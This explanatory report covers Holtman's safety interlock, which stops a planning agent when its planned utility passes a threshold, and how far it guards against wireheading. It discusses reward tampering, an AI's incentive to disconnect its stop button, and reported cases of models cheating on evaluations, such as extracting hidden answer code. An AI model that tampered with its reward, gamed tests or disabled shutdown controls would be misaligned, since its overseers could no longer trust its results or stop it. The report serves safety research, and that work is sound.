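# Safety interlocks that stop an agent when its planned utility passes a threshold, and how far they protect against wireheading

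## What are wireheading and a safety interlock?

Wireheading means gaining high reward by altering the reward signal, or whatever computes it, instead of doing the task the designers meant to reward. A safety interlock is a mechanism that stops a machine when a stated condition holds. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, described an interlock for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical kind of machine that would match or exceed people at solving problems in general. The interlock halts an agent when the expected reward of the best plan it has found exceeds a set limit. Holtman meant it to guard against a sudden growth in the agent's power, and noted that it would suppress wireheading as well. How well it does that depends on how the agent plans and how much reward it calculates for a wireheading plan.

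### Agents, rewards and plans

Holtman uses "agent" to mean an autonomous system programmed to use sensors and actuators (motors, arms, valves) to achieve specific goals. Its designer expresses the goals as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens in each time step. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that builds agents to collect as much of this reward as they can. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that this approach splits getting a task done into building an agent that is good at raising reward and building a reward process whose numbers follow the task. Wireheading stops the numbers from following the task. Everitt and his colleagues expect problems of this sort to become more common as agents become more capable.

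Reward in the future counts for less than reward now. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent multiplies a reward one step away by 0.99, a reward two steps away by 0.99², and so on; a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its value. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the agent runs without end. Expected utility is this discounted total, averaged over the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, with γ for the discount factor and R for the reward in each step:

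U = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

The agents in this report plan with a learned model. From a record of past observations, the agent builds a predictor of what will follow each action it might take. It uses the predictor to calculate the expected utility of candidate plans, then carries out the first action of the best one. At the next step it plans again, using anything it has learned since. Holtman calls the modelled future the planning world. The expected utility of the best plan in the planning world is the planned utility, U_p. Such an agent can choose a plan that nobody has ever tried if the model predicts a high reward for it.

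### The paperclip agent

Holtman's example is an agent that earns reward for producing paperclips. A sensor counts the clips as they come off the line, some distance from the agent's computer. In every time step, the sensor sends the count as a digital signal to the computer's input registers, which are small memory cells that hold incoming data. The reward function reads these registers and returns whatever number they hold as the reward.

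Suppose that honest work yields 4,000 clips a step and that the discount factor is 0.99. (These figures are illustrative, as is the limit below, and describe no real system.) The honest plan, meaning the best plan that earns reward by doing the intended task, then has the value

4,000 + 0.99 × 4,000 + 0.99² × 4,000 + … = 4,000 / (1 − 0.99) = 400,000.

Let the limit on planned utility, the threshold U_max, be 450,000. A steady output of 4,500 clips a step would just reach it.

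The agent could raise the number in the registers by making more clips, by altering the sensor so that it sends higher counts, or by altering its own computer so that higher numbers appear without any signal from the sensor. Holtman counts interference with the sensor or the registers as tampering. He considers tampering with the registers especially undesirable, because an agent that breaks into its own hardware to reach them may also wreck whatever else is there, including the software of any safety interlock.

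Such plans are a worry because a tampering agent can aim for an enormous number instead of 5,000 or 50,000 clips. Holtman suggests 10^10000, a one followed by ten thousand zeros. Suppose the plan has only a 1% chance of delivering that number for a single step, and otherwise ruins the factory and earns nothing ever again. Its expected utility is still about 0.01 × 10^10000, or 10^9998, against 400,000 for honest work. The chance of success would have to fall to roughly 4 in 10^9995 before the two plans were equal. At this discount factor, tampering would still have the higher expected utility even if the payoff were more than two million steps away.

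Holtman's number is too large for an ordinary 64-bit register, which holds at most about 1.8 × 10^19. But 1% of that maximum is still several hundred billion times the value of the honest plan. The conclusion depends much more on whether the agent's model contains the option. An agent cannot find a plan that alters the sensor housing or the registers if its model includes neither. Holtman assumes a learning system accurate enough to include them in the model.

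### Tampering and badly written rewards

Tampering is any interference with the sensor, data link, reward function or computer used to produce the agent's reward. Wireheading is tampering that implants very high values. An agent that adjusted its sensor to report 4,100 clips for every 4,000 actual clips would be tampering, but the increase would be too small to call wireheading.

An agent can also fail without tampering with its reward signal. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives the example of a robot whose designers want it to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon discovers that driving in circles earns the most reward. Its sensors and reward computation work correctly, but the designers chose the wrong behavior to reward. The paperclip agent would fail in the same way if it made clips too flimsy to hold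 paper and the sensor correctly counted each one.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) classes both failures as reward hacking, which it describes as a generalization of wireheading. In its example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up may make messes in order to clean them. Wireheading is the special case that arises because a reward "must be computed somewhere", in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent able to act broadly enough in the world can tamper with it there. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the two more sharply and exclude the "gaming" of a reward function from what they call reward tampering.

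The distinction between a badly specified reward and wireheading matters because the remedies differ. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) found that small language models inflate their own grades when the grade is the reward. It argues that a badly specified reward calls for a better specification, whereas wireheading calls for a design in which the agent has no control over its reward signal. A cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and shuts its eyes is one borderline case, because it exploits a poor specification by interfering with its own sensor.

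### From rats to gridworlds

The word "wireheading" comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner implanted wire electrodes in the reward areas of rats' brains and let the rats trigger a small current by pressing a lever. Yampolskiy's 2014 survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, recounts that the rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and lost all interest in food, water and sleep until they died.

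Yampolskiy found very few cases of wireheading in machines, and the two historical ones he gives both come from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it contributed to a good result. One rule arose that only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, and this gave it a very high rating. Lenat fixed the problem by separating the code that computed the ratings from the code that Eurisko could modify.

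The theoretical argument is about what any sufficiently capable reward maximizer would do. Ring and Orseau's version uses a "delusion box", a program that the agent writes as part of its action. The program sits between the environment and the agent and can rewrite every observation, including the reward, before the agent receives it. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so an agent using the box can give itself 1 in every step. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box then gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward in every world that has no box. Using the box therefore gives a higher expected reward once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent needs to be only a little more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

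Ring and Orseau present this as an argument, not a full proof. They reach the same conclusion for agents built to attain a fixed goal or to predict their inputs, but an agent built to gain knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little from a box it has programmed itself. Their result also shows that wireheading does not require an astronomically large reward. Even when reward cannot exceed 1, the agent chooses the box because the box provides reward reliably. According to an entry on LessWrong, an online forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI, a theoretical model of an optimal reinforcement learner. He argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

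Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, called the delusion box "in a sense" a formalization of wireheading and proposed that an agent could avoid it by computing its utility from its learned model of the world instead of from its raw observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he is confident are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. His judgement concerns the dogs as his mental model represents them, so an illusion of happy dogs would be no use to him. Hibbard's second paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, added that such an agent can raise its utility by estimating the state of the world more accurately. This gives it a reason to avoid distorting its observations, although the reason disappears in a fully predictable world. Hibbard supported the proposal with worked examples but did not prove the general case. Yampolskiy surveyed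 this and many other proposed remedies and concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for self-improving machines above a certain capacity.

Aslanides (2016) demonstrated the planner's behaviour in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis at the Australian National University, using software that runs simplified versions of AIXI in a web browser. The agent searches a gridworld, a maze of square tiles, for a tile that dispenses reward. For the wireheading experiment, Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. Once the agent steps on it, every observation carries the largest reward feasible in the programming language, about 10^16.

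At first the agent explores normally, because it plans only six steps ahead and the special tile is further away than that. Once the tile is within six steps, the agent stops searching for the dispenser and heads straight for the tile. After it arrives, every action earns the maximum reward, and it does nothing useful again. Aslanides built this opportunity into the maze on purpose, so the experiment is not evidence that agents will come across such opportunities by themselves. But the value of the agent's best plan must have risen by many orders of magnitude when the tile came into range, before the agent had touched its sensors.

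### Interlocks

Many ordinary machines have interlocks. A microwave oven, for example, has door switches that cut power to the microwave generator when the door opens, even if time remains on the timer. The switches respond to an open door, which is easy to sense, rather than to a hand inside the oven. They therefore cut the power in the dangerous case and in many harmless ones.

Holtman gives his agent three safety interlocks and designs it to ignore them when planning. The first is an emergency stop button for the people in charge. The second stops the agent after a fixed number of time steps, in case those people can no longer press the button. The third stops it when its planned utility, U_p, exceeds the threshold, U_max.

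Holtman's first purpose for this last device was to protect against an intelligence explosion, a rapid and unexpected rise in an agent's intelligence or power that leaves human overseers too little time to react. Planned utility is a suitable trigger because it measures how well the agent expects to achieve its goals. Holtman treats the ability to achieve goals as a general measure of power, whether it comes from cleverness, resources or something else. If the paperclip agent's planned utility went from 400,000 to 4 million overnight, its overseers would want it to stop even before they knew what had caused the jump.

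Amodei and colleagues had already suggested using trip wires to stop an agent that hacks its reward. These are plausible vulnerabilities that the designers plant and monitor, so that they can halt the agent as soon as it exploits one. A trip wire responds to something the agent has done, whereas Holtman's interlock responds to a prediction, and later in the same paper he pointed out what this means for wireheading. The 10^9998 that makes the gamble on the registers win is a planned utility, so the interlock compares it with 450,000 once the agent's model contains a plausible way to carry out the gamble. Holtman wanted to do more than suppress wireheading by stopping the agent, so he then turned to measures that would make it less likely to choose a tampering plan in the first place.

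## How does an interlock on planned utility stop an agent?

Holtman's safety interlock (SI) agent consists of a planner and a few lines of logic. The planner looks for the plan with the highest expected utility, and the logic decides whether the planner's chosen action reaches the motors and valves. All three interlocks are part of the logic, and the planner works as if they did not exist. Most of the design's unusual features follow from this.

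### From observations to planned utility

The specification also describes a learning world, in which the agent acts and gathers observations. For a deployed agent, this is the real world. The agent's computer builds a new planning world in every time step.

A step begins when the agent observes the state of its environment, s. For the paperclip agent, s covers the machines, the clip sensor, the stop button and the people nearby. In the simplest version the agent observes all of this, though a realistic agent would have to estimate it from limited sensors. The agent then adds an entry to its observational record, o, giving the previous state, the action it took and the state that followed. The record can start empty or with data from earlier training runs or a simulator.

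The learned predictor, L, gives the probability of each possible next state for any state and action. It is an estimate of S, the rule the real environment follows. Holtman calls a learning system perfect if L eventually equals S, which is generally impossible outside toy worlds. He calls it reasonable if L eventually comes close enough to S for the application. The designers decide what counts as close enough, for example by setting a minimum score on a benchmark.

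The planning world starts from the current state and runs forward according to L. In it, the planner searches for the best policy, a policy being a rule that picks an action for every state. The value of that policy is U_p:

U_p = the maximum, over all policies, of E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Every reward in this sum is predicted, and step 0 is always the present. The paperclip agent therefore has a planned utility of 400,000 on its first day, and still has 400,000 after a thousand steps of honest work. No real planner can search every policy, so in practice U_p is the value of the best plan it has found. A high-reward plan that the search misses does not raise U_p.

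In the planning world, the reward function reads modelled input registers, so a predicted 4,000 counts as 4,000 whether the agent would get it by making clips or by using a screwdriver to tamper with its inputs. Designers therefore need to understand very little of the model to use the interlock. Holtman allows for planning worlds that are "almost a black box", in which designers can interpret little beyond the predicted sensor readings. The planner still has to assign a value to its best plan, and the interlock uses only that value.

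### The change from "go" to "stop"

The logic between planner and actuators keeps a mode variable, m, which is either "go" or "stop". Two rules govern it:

- **Action:** if m is "go", perform the action that the best policy picks for the current state. If m is "stop", perform the null action, which means doing nothing.
- **Mode:** set m to "stop" if it is already "stop", or if someone has pressed the stop button, or if the running time t exceeds T_max, or if U_p exceeds U_max. Otherwise leave it at "go".

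Any one of these conditions is enough to stop the agent. The comparison with the threshold is strict, so the agent keeps running at a steady output of 4,500 clips a step but would stop at 4,501. Being at "stop" is itself a reason to stay there, so the agent never restarts by itself, and Holtman specifies no reset.

Doing nothing for ever is the simplest way to stop, but it can be dangerous. If the paperclip agent is heating wire when the interlock trips, the null action may leave the heater on. Holtman therefore suggests that a more advanced design could switch to a prepared shutdown policy, which in this factory might turn off the heater and park the robot arms.

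Suppose that the paperclip agent's learning system discovers the input registers, perhaps by observing the hardware directly or by reading the computer's design documentation on the internet, a route Holtman mentions. Three successive steps could then go as follows, again with illustrative figures.

| Step | What the model contains | Best plan | U_p | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | The factory, but not the registers | Make clips | 400,000 | go |
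| 1,001 | The registers, and a 1% chance of writing 10^10000 into them | Gamble on the registers | about 10^9998 | stop |
| 1,002 | The registers, now behind a cover that the agent cannot open | Make clips | 400,000 | stop |

At step 1,001 the agent's model has changed, but nothing else in the factory has. The agent stays halted even though, by step 1,002, an engineer has fitted a cover and honest work is the best plan again.

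### Whether the first action gets out

The two rules do not specify which one the agent applies first within a time step. If it updates the mode first, m changes to "stop" at step 1,001, so the agent sends the null action and the gamble never begins. If it acts first, m is still "go" from the previous step, so the agent carries out the first action of the gamble and goes idle only at step 1,002.

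In discussing the agent's failure modes, Holtman assumes that the interlock stops the agent before it acts on its plan. He considers a plan to coerce people whose expected utility exceeds the threshold, and writes that the interlock will stop the agent "before it can even take the first step".

If the agent acted before the mode changed, the harm would depend on how much it could do in one step. An agent that has to cross the factory floor to reach its computer would barely have moved. But Holtman also describes an agent with an input terminal, through which people can replace its reward function. That agent can carry out its whole plan in one step, by entering a new function that returns 10^10000. A first action that damaged the computer might also disable the interlock before the mode could change.

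An engineer can avoid both problems by holding back each action until the logic has compared U_p with U_max. The planner already has a value for its best plan when it proposes an action, so the comparison should add almost no delay.

### A planning world without interlocks

The SI agent's planning world has no mode variable. Holtman gives the same planning world to a plain agent without interlocks, which he calls a factual planner because its planning world projects the real future as well as its learning system allows. For the SI agent, this planning world is deliberately counterfactual, because it models an agent that cannot stop when the real one can.

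The planning world includes the stop button, and the agent can correctly predict when someone will press it. But in that world, pressing the button does not stop the agent, which goes on making clips and collecting reward.

The agent's plans also ignore the running-time limit, T_max. With ten steps left, the paperclip agent's planned utility is still 400,000, although the clips it will make in that time are worth only about 38,000. It might spend all ten steps building a machine that would take fifty steps to yield a net gain in clips. This is wasteful, but it also means the agent has no reason to try to extend its running time.

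Consider, by contrast, an agent whose planner does model the interlock. Suppose that the overseers will press the stop button after 100 more steps, and that either agent could disconnect the button by giving up one step's output. The two planners would value the options like this:

| Plan | Value when the planning world includes the interlock | Value in the SI agent's planning world |
|---|---|---|
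| Leave the button alone and make clips | 253,600 | 400,000 |
| Disconnect the button, then make clips | 396,000 | 396,000 |

With the interlock in the model, leaving the button alone yields 4,000 clips a step for 100 steps and then nothing, which comes to 400,000 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 253,600. Disconnecting the button loses 4,000 clips now but preserves the production that the press would have ended, for a net gain of more than 140,000. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, reports the common concern that many objectives give an AI system an incentive to preserve itself, and this is an example. The SI agent would only lose 4,000 clips by disconnecting the button.

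In Holtman's terms, the SI agent has no direct incentive to resist being stopped, because pressing the stop button does not by itself change the agent's reward in the planning world. The agent can still have an indirect incentive if putting the button out of reach would help it carry out some other plan, such as threatening people until they make paperclips.

Holtman defines an agent as indifferent to a feature of its planning world if U_p stays the same whatever replaces that feature. When only the time of the button press varies, the SI agent's planned utility is 400,000 whether the press comes after one step, after 100 steps or never. For the planner that models the interlock, if it leaves the button alone, the corresponding values are 4,000, 253,600 and 400,000.

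The threshold on planned utility can create the same motive as the button, even without any tampering. Suppose a second production line will open in 300 steps, whatever the agent does, and will double the agent's output. Planned utility is about 419,600 today. It rises as the opening gets closer, because the agent discounts the extra clips less heavily, and it passes 450,000 in 94 steps. A planner that modelled the interlock would foresee the halt and value its remaining 94 steps of work at about 244,500, against about 415,600 for disabling the interlock first. The SI agent compares its planned utility of 419,600 with 415,600, leaves the interlock alone and halts in step 94.

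Leaving the interlock out of the planning world also avoids a logical circle. Suppose the planned utility tested by the interlock already took the test into account. If the gamble on the registers were worth 10^9998, it would trip the interlock and so yield no utility. But a plan with no utility would not trip the interlock, so the gamble could go ahead and would be worth 10^9998 again. In Holtman's design, the planner values the gamble without considering the interlock, and the interlock then compares that value with the threshold.

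In a later forum comment, Holtman described these agents as maximizing utility in a "pretend/counterfactual world model" and said they can be equivalent to agents built with Stuart Armstrong's earlier "indifference methods". Holtman's own earlier version of those methods adds a balancing term to the reward function to cancel the incentive. Counterfactual planning leaves the reward function unchanged and changes the world in which the agent applies it, which Holtman considers easier to interpret.

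### Would a rational agent remove its interlocks?

An obvious objection is that the interlocks conflict with the agent's goals. The reward function defines those goals, and a halted agent collects much less reward over the long term than a running one. A sufficiently intelligent agent should therefore develop an incentive to remove its interlocks.

Holtman finds this reasoning "somewhat compelling" but wrong, because it assumes that the agents in the planning world and the learning world are the same. Only the planning-world agent maximizes the paperclip reward, and it has no interlocks to remove. The learning-world agent performs the actions chosen in the planning world while its mode is "go" and does nothing when its mode is "stop".

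For readers who insist that a rational agent in the learning world must also be maximizing something, Holtman supplies a second reward function, which gives 1 point whenever the agent does what its own policy prescribes and 0 points otherwise. The SI agent maximizes this reward because it earns the point in every step, including those in which its policy prescribes the null action, so removing the interlock would not increase its reward.

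The second reward function proves little about safety because, as Holtman says, one can declare any behavior rational in this way. An agent whose policy was to smash its stop button would also earn full reward for following its policy. The reward function does refute the inference that a rational agent will remove its interlocks, since that inference requires a particular reward, calculated in a particular world. Holtman later asked, "judge one's conduct by its consequences in what world exactly?"

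Greater intelligence does not remove the difference between the two worlds either. A more intelligent SI agent would have a more accurate L, which better predicts the factory, the overseers and the button, or a more thorough search, which finds more valuable plans. Neither adds a mode variable to the planning world. The objection holds for agents whose planners model their own interlocks, and Holtman agrees that such agents are easy to construct. He also accepts that an SI agent could damage its interlocks for other reasons, such as a bad prediction or a random exploratory action.

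### Can a learned model rediscover the off switch?

Holtman posted a shorter account of the design, *Creating AGI Safety Interlocks*, on an online forum in February 2021. A reader asked how designers could keep the interlock out of the agent's model if the agent builds that model from scratch, as a giant network of concepts that it keeps revising. If the designers knew which node stood for "I get turned off", they could block every inference that passed through it, or prevent the agent from attaching a negative value to it.

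The reader did not see how the designers could reliably find the node for the idea that people can turn the agent off. If they deleted it, the agent could reinvent it, because it might infer that people could turn it off even if it had never seen this happen. The agent might also represent the idea in four unconnected ways, and the designers would have to find all four.

Holtman replied that programmers write the outer structure of the planning world by hand. This structure contains the sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the rule that the planner's policy chooses every action. The learning system supplies only L, which determines what happens inside each state, so the designers do not have to search L for a concept of the off switch. Even if L contains four such concepts, all accurate about when someone will press the button, the modelled agent still keeps acting after the press.

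The reader then asked how this differed from building an off switch and not telling the agent about it. Holtman answered that a reasonably curious agent would eventually learn about the switch, and that safety would then depend on what the agent did next. His design is meant for an agent that already knows about the switch.

This answer depends on how accurately L represents the environment. Holtman said that if L equals S, the probability of a direct incentive is provably zero. If L contains a large enough mistake of the right kind, the incentive can return. In his example, L wrongly predicts that pressing the button will set off explosives and destroy the paperclip factory. The agent then has a direct incentive to prevent the press, even though its planning world has no interlock.

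A subtler mistake would be for L to model the agent's own computer, including its interlocks. Holtman described two versions. In the first, L predicts the next state from what the real computer would do and ignores the action the planner is considering. All plans then lead to the same predicted future, and the agent freezes up.

In the second, L gives equal weight to the planner's action and to what the real computer would do. If the button is due to be pressed in 100 steps, L would predict that, once it is down, the factory responds to the planned action half the time and to the null action the other half. Expected output would then drop to 2,000 clips a step. Leaving the button alone would be worth about 326,800 and disconnecting it about 396,000, so the agent would again have a direct incentive to disconnect it.

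Holtman thought such mistakes very unlikely in a high-quality learning system, but he wanted the agent to start with an L already close to S. He explained that a good fit to past data is not enough, because the action in each step of the observational record is the same as the computer's output. A predictor that ignored the action and used a model of the computer instead could fit the record perfectly. To count as reasonable, L must also be right about combinations of state and action that have never occurred. For this, Holtman relied on a preference for simpler predictors, helped by a large record and random exploratory actions, and claimed only that this would "usually" link the predictions to the right actions.

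The interlock makes some of the necessary data scarce. Once someone presses the button, the SI agent sends only null actions, so its ordinary record has no examples of an agent working with the button down. From that record, a learning system could infer either that null actions produce no clips or that a pressed button prevents clips. The second inference would give the agent a reason to keep people from pressing the button. Designers could tell the two apart by simulating an agent that keeps working after a press, and Holtman's design allows the initial record to include simulator data.

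The location of the interlock matters too, even if learning is perfect. Holtman counts the actuators as part of the environment, and the mode variable affects only the commands that leave the computer. If the stop button instead cut the power to the paperclip machines, that would be an event in the environment, and an accurate L would predict that a press ends production. The agent would then have a direct incentive to protect the power supply, just as it would if the explosives were real. To avoid this incentive, the designers have to put the interlock inside the agent's computer, which also contains the input registers that a wireheading plan would attack.

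## What does a reading above the threshold show, and where should the threshold be set?

When the interlock stops the paperclip agent, its overseers learn that the best plan in the planning world had a utility above 450,000, but not why. To decide whether the halt was justified and whether 450,000 was a sensible limit, they need to know what planned utility measures and what can raise it.

### Power and intelligence

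Holtman notes that machine learning researchers usually treat this kind of figure as a measure of intelligence. In a well-known 2007 definition, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Planned utility covers only one goal in one environment, and it comes from the agent's own model.

Holtman's interpretation of planned utility as power follows Bertrand Russell, whose 1938 book *Power* treats power as the ability to achieve intended effects. Someone with a lot of one kind of power can usually use it to get another kind. For example, a rich person can hire clever advisers.

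An agent's power and intelligence can easily change independently. If the owners give the paperclip agent a second, identical production line, U_p doubles to 800,000 although the agent is no cleverer. A cleverer agent whose machines already run at their physical limit may show no increase in U_p. Overseers who fear losing control have reason to care about both machinery and insight, so it is more useful for them to read U_p as a measure of power.

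An agent that cannot improve its own computer might build a second, more capable machine to work for it. U_p also includes the clips that the agent expects from this machine, so the interlock may stop the agent before it finishes building. But Holtman points out that if U_p passes the threshold only after the second machine has started, the interlock stops the agent and leaves the second machine running.

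U_p is still an imperfect measure of power. It includes only power that the agent can turn into reward, so an agent that could shut down a city's electricity, but would gain no clips by doing so, still has a U_p of 400,000. U_p is also a prediction, so an agent with an overoptimistic model appears more powerful than it is.

### Four causes of one reading

Suppose U_p rises from 400,000 to 500,000. Any of the following could be responsible:

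| Cause | What has changed | Predicted reward per step | Clips the plan would really make per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | The agent has worked out a faster way to bend wire | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Resources | The owners have added a quarter more machinery | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Tampering | The agent has found a way to make the sensor count every fourth clip twice | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Model error | The model overestimates the machines' speed by a quarter | 5,000 | 4,000 |

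Only the last column distinguishes a plan to make more clips from a plan to tamper with the sensor, and it can't be filled in for a halted agent, which makes no clips. Stopping the agent before it acts is safer, but then nobody can check the prediction against the result. The overseers could instead examine the plan, if they can interpret enough of the model to see whether the robot arm is heading for the wire bender or the sensor.

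The size of the reading sometimes narrows down its cause. No factory could make 10^10000 clips in a step, so a U_p of 10^9998 must come from tampering or a gross error. A reading of 500,000 could have any of the four causes.

Russell's definition does not rule out tampering either. An agent that can write a huge number into its registers has great power over the quantity it was built to increase, though its power to make paperclips may be no greater than before.

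### A real measurement that mixes ability with cheating

METR (2026), which tests AI models, met a similar difficulty in June 2026 when it measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes software tasks. It expresses the result as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in the model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. METR defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

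The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks.

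METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

The comparison is imperfect, because a time horizon is not a planned utility and GPT-5.6 Sol is not an SI agent. METR also had the advantage of completed runs that it could inspect and sort, while the paperclip agent's overseers would have only a single prediction. Even with those runs, METR needed outside evidence to interpret the number.

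Other models cheat too. On CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. In a November update, METR added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks extend the range of the measurement, but someone still has to decide how to score a run that cheats.

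### Why the best plan looks better than it is

Model error is the only one of the four causes that planning itself makes worse. A planner compares many plans, and its model overrates some and underrates others, so the plan with the highest estimate is likely to be overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose this way should expect disappointment even if each estimate, taken alone, is right on average.

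In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The disappointment is smaller when the true values differ. It averages 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixes an error in their original simulation.

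Now suppose that the paperclip agent compares several honest plans, each truly worth 400,000, and that its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20,000, or 5%. Nothing is wrong in the factory, yet the interlock can still trip:

| Plans compared | Average value of the highest estimate | Chance that it exceeds 450,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 416,900 | 1.9% |
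| 30 | 440,900 | 17% |
| 100 | 450,200 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 464,800 | 99.8% |

So a more thorough search causes more false alarms, even with the same model and factory. The table exaggerates the problem to the extent that similar plans share errors. If three-quarters of the error variance is common to all plans, the average overstatement is half as large.

But a false alarm becomes more likely the more steps the agent runs, and a single one halts it for good. With only three plans and independent errors at each step, the agent would have about a 15% chance of still running after 100 steps. A real model changes slowly, so its errors would persist between steps and the agent would probably last longer.

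*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends a Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with a prior expectation of what such plans are worth. If designers expect 400,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000, and the estimates have the 5% error above, an estimate of 450,000 falls to 410,000. The same arithmetic would cut a wireheading plan's estimate of 10^9998 to about a fifth of its size, which is still far above any threshold a designer would choose. The correction can therefore remove many false alarms while still letting the interlock stop plans with astronomical predicted rewards.

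### The threshold depends on the scale of the reward

U_p is measured in units of reward, and the designers choose the unit. If they award two points per clip instead of one, the honest plan is worth 800,000. The agent would make the same choices as before, but the interlock stops it in the first step.

Adding a constant c to the reward in every step has a similar effect. It raises the value of every plan by

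c + 0.99c + 0.99²c + … = c / (1 − 0.99) = 100c.

A bonus of 501 points a step, whatever the agent does, therefore raises the honest plan to 450,100 and halts the agent. The ranking of the plans stays the same because they all receive the bonus. If the designers instead award one point per box of 100 clips, the honest plan is worth only 4,000, and even a hundredfold rise in output would stay below the old threshold.

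Planned utility also depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, the original honest plan would be worth 800,000. A threshold of 450,000 therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the reward function and the discount factor.

This is a problem for an agent whose reward function people can replace while it runs, as in Holtman's designs with an input terminal. The SI agent's U_max is fixed, so combining the two designs would require a new threshold with each new reward function, and both would have to take effect at the same time. If a function that doubled the points per clip took effect one step before its new threshold, the agent would stop permanently.

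When designers change an agent's reward function, they can't always find the new threshold by multiplying the old one. In one of Holtman's examples, an agent's owners first reward it for the number of smiling people, then discover a loophole and exclude people on smile-inducing drugs. This lowers the value of the best honest plan by an amount that the owners have to estimate again. If they don't lower the threshold too, it becomes looser just after they have caught the agent exploiting a mistake.

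Designers can remove the arbitrary scale by subtracting the value of doing nothing from both U_p and the value of the honest plan, then dividing the first result by the second. Doubling the reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change this ratio. The original threshold corresponds to a ratio of 1.125, since doing nothing earns no clips. But designers still need a trustworthy value for the honest plan, and they have to find it again for each new reward function.

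### Placing the limit

A threshold close to the utility the agent would plan for without tampering causes false halts, but a higher one gives less warning of a real increase in the agent's power and lets more tampering plans go undetected.

The table below gives rough figures for the first two effects. The false halts are calculated for 100 honest plans, with the same 5% errors drawn afresh in each step. The warning time is the number of steps between the interlock tripping and a tenfold rise in output, assuming that the rise comes on a fixed date, the agent correctly foresees it, and there are no errors.

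| U_max | Chance of a false halt within 10,000 steps | Warning before a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 450,000 | almost certain | 425 steps |
| 500,000 | 25% | 356 steps |
| 520,000 | 0.1% | 338 steps |
| 800,000 | negligible | 218 steps |
| 2,000,000 | negligible | 80 steps |
| 4,000,000 | negligible | none |

On these assumptions, 450,000 is a poor choice of threshold. Raising it to 520,000 removes nearly all the false halts but shortens the warning by 87 steps. Going much higher shortens the warning further for almost no benefit. If the model's errors were 1% instead of 5%, a threshold of 450,000 would cause practically no false halts, so designers need to measure their model's errors before they choose.

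They should also expect some errors to be worse than the table assumes. A wrong belief about the machines' speed raises every plan's estimate at once, and large mistakes are often more common than a normal distribution implies.

The threshold should also leave room for the agent to find legitimate ways to make more clips. For a separate safeguard that caps the reward per step, Holtman suggests 5,000 clips as a high estimate of what the agent could make in one step, even with drastically better methods. Making that many at every step forever would give a utility of 500,000. Adding the same 120,000 margin for error that separates 520,000 from 400,000 gives a threshold of 620,000.

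### Who may raise it after a false halt?

Suppose the agent halts, an engineer finds nothing wrong, and the factory stands idle. The agent has no direct incentive to have the limit raised, but its owners do, because raising U_max takes a moment and gets the machines running again. Each false halt gives them a reason to raise it further, and nobody has an obvious reason to lower it after a month of smooth production.

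Such pressure can be strong even in ordinary factories. DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, describes a report for which investigators consulted about 1,000 safety experts. The experts estimated that people had defeated the protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, either permanently or temporarily. One motive was to simplify or speed up work.

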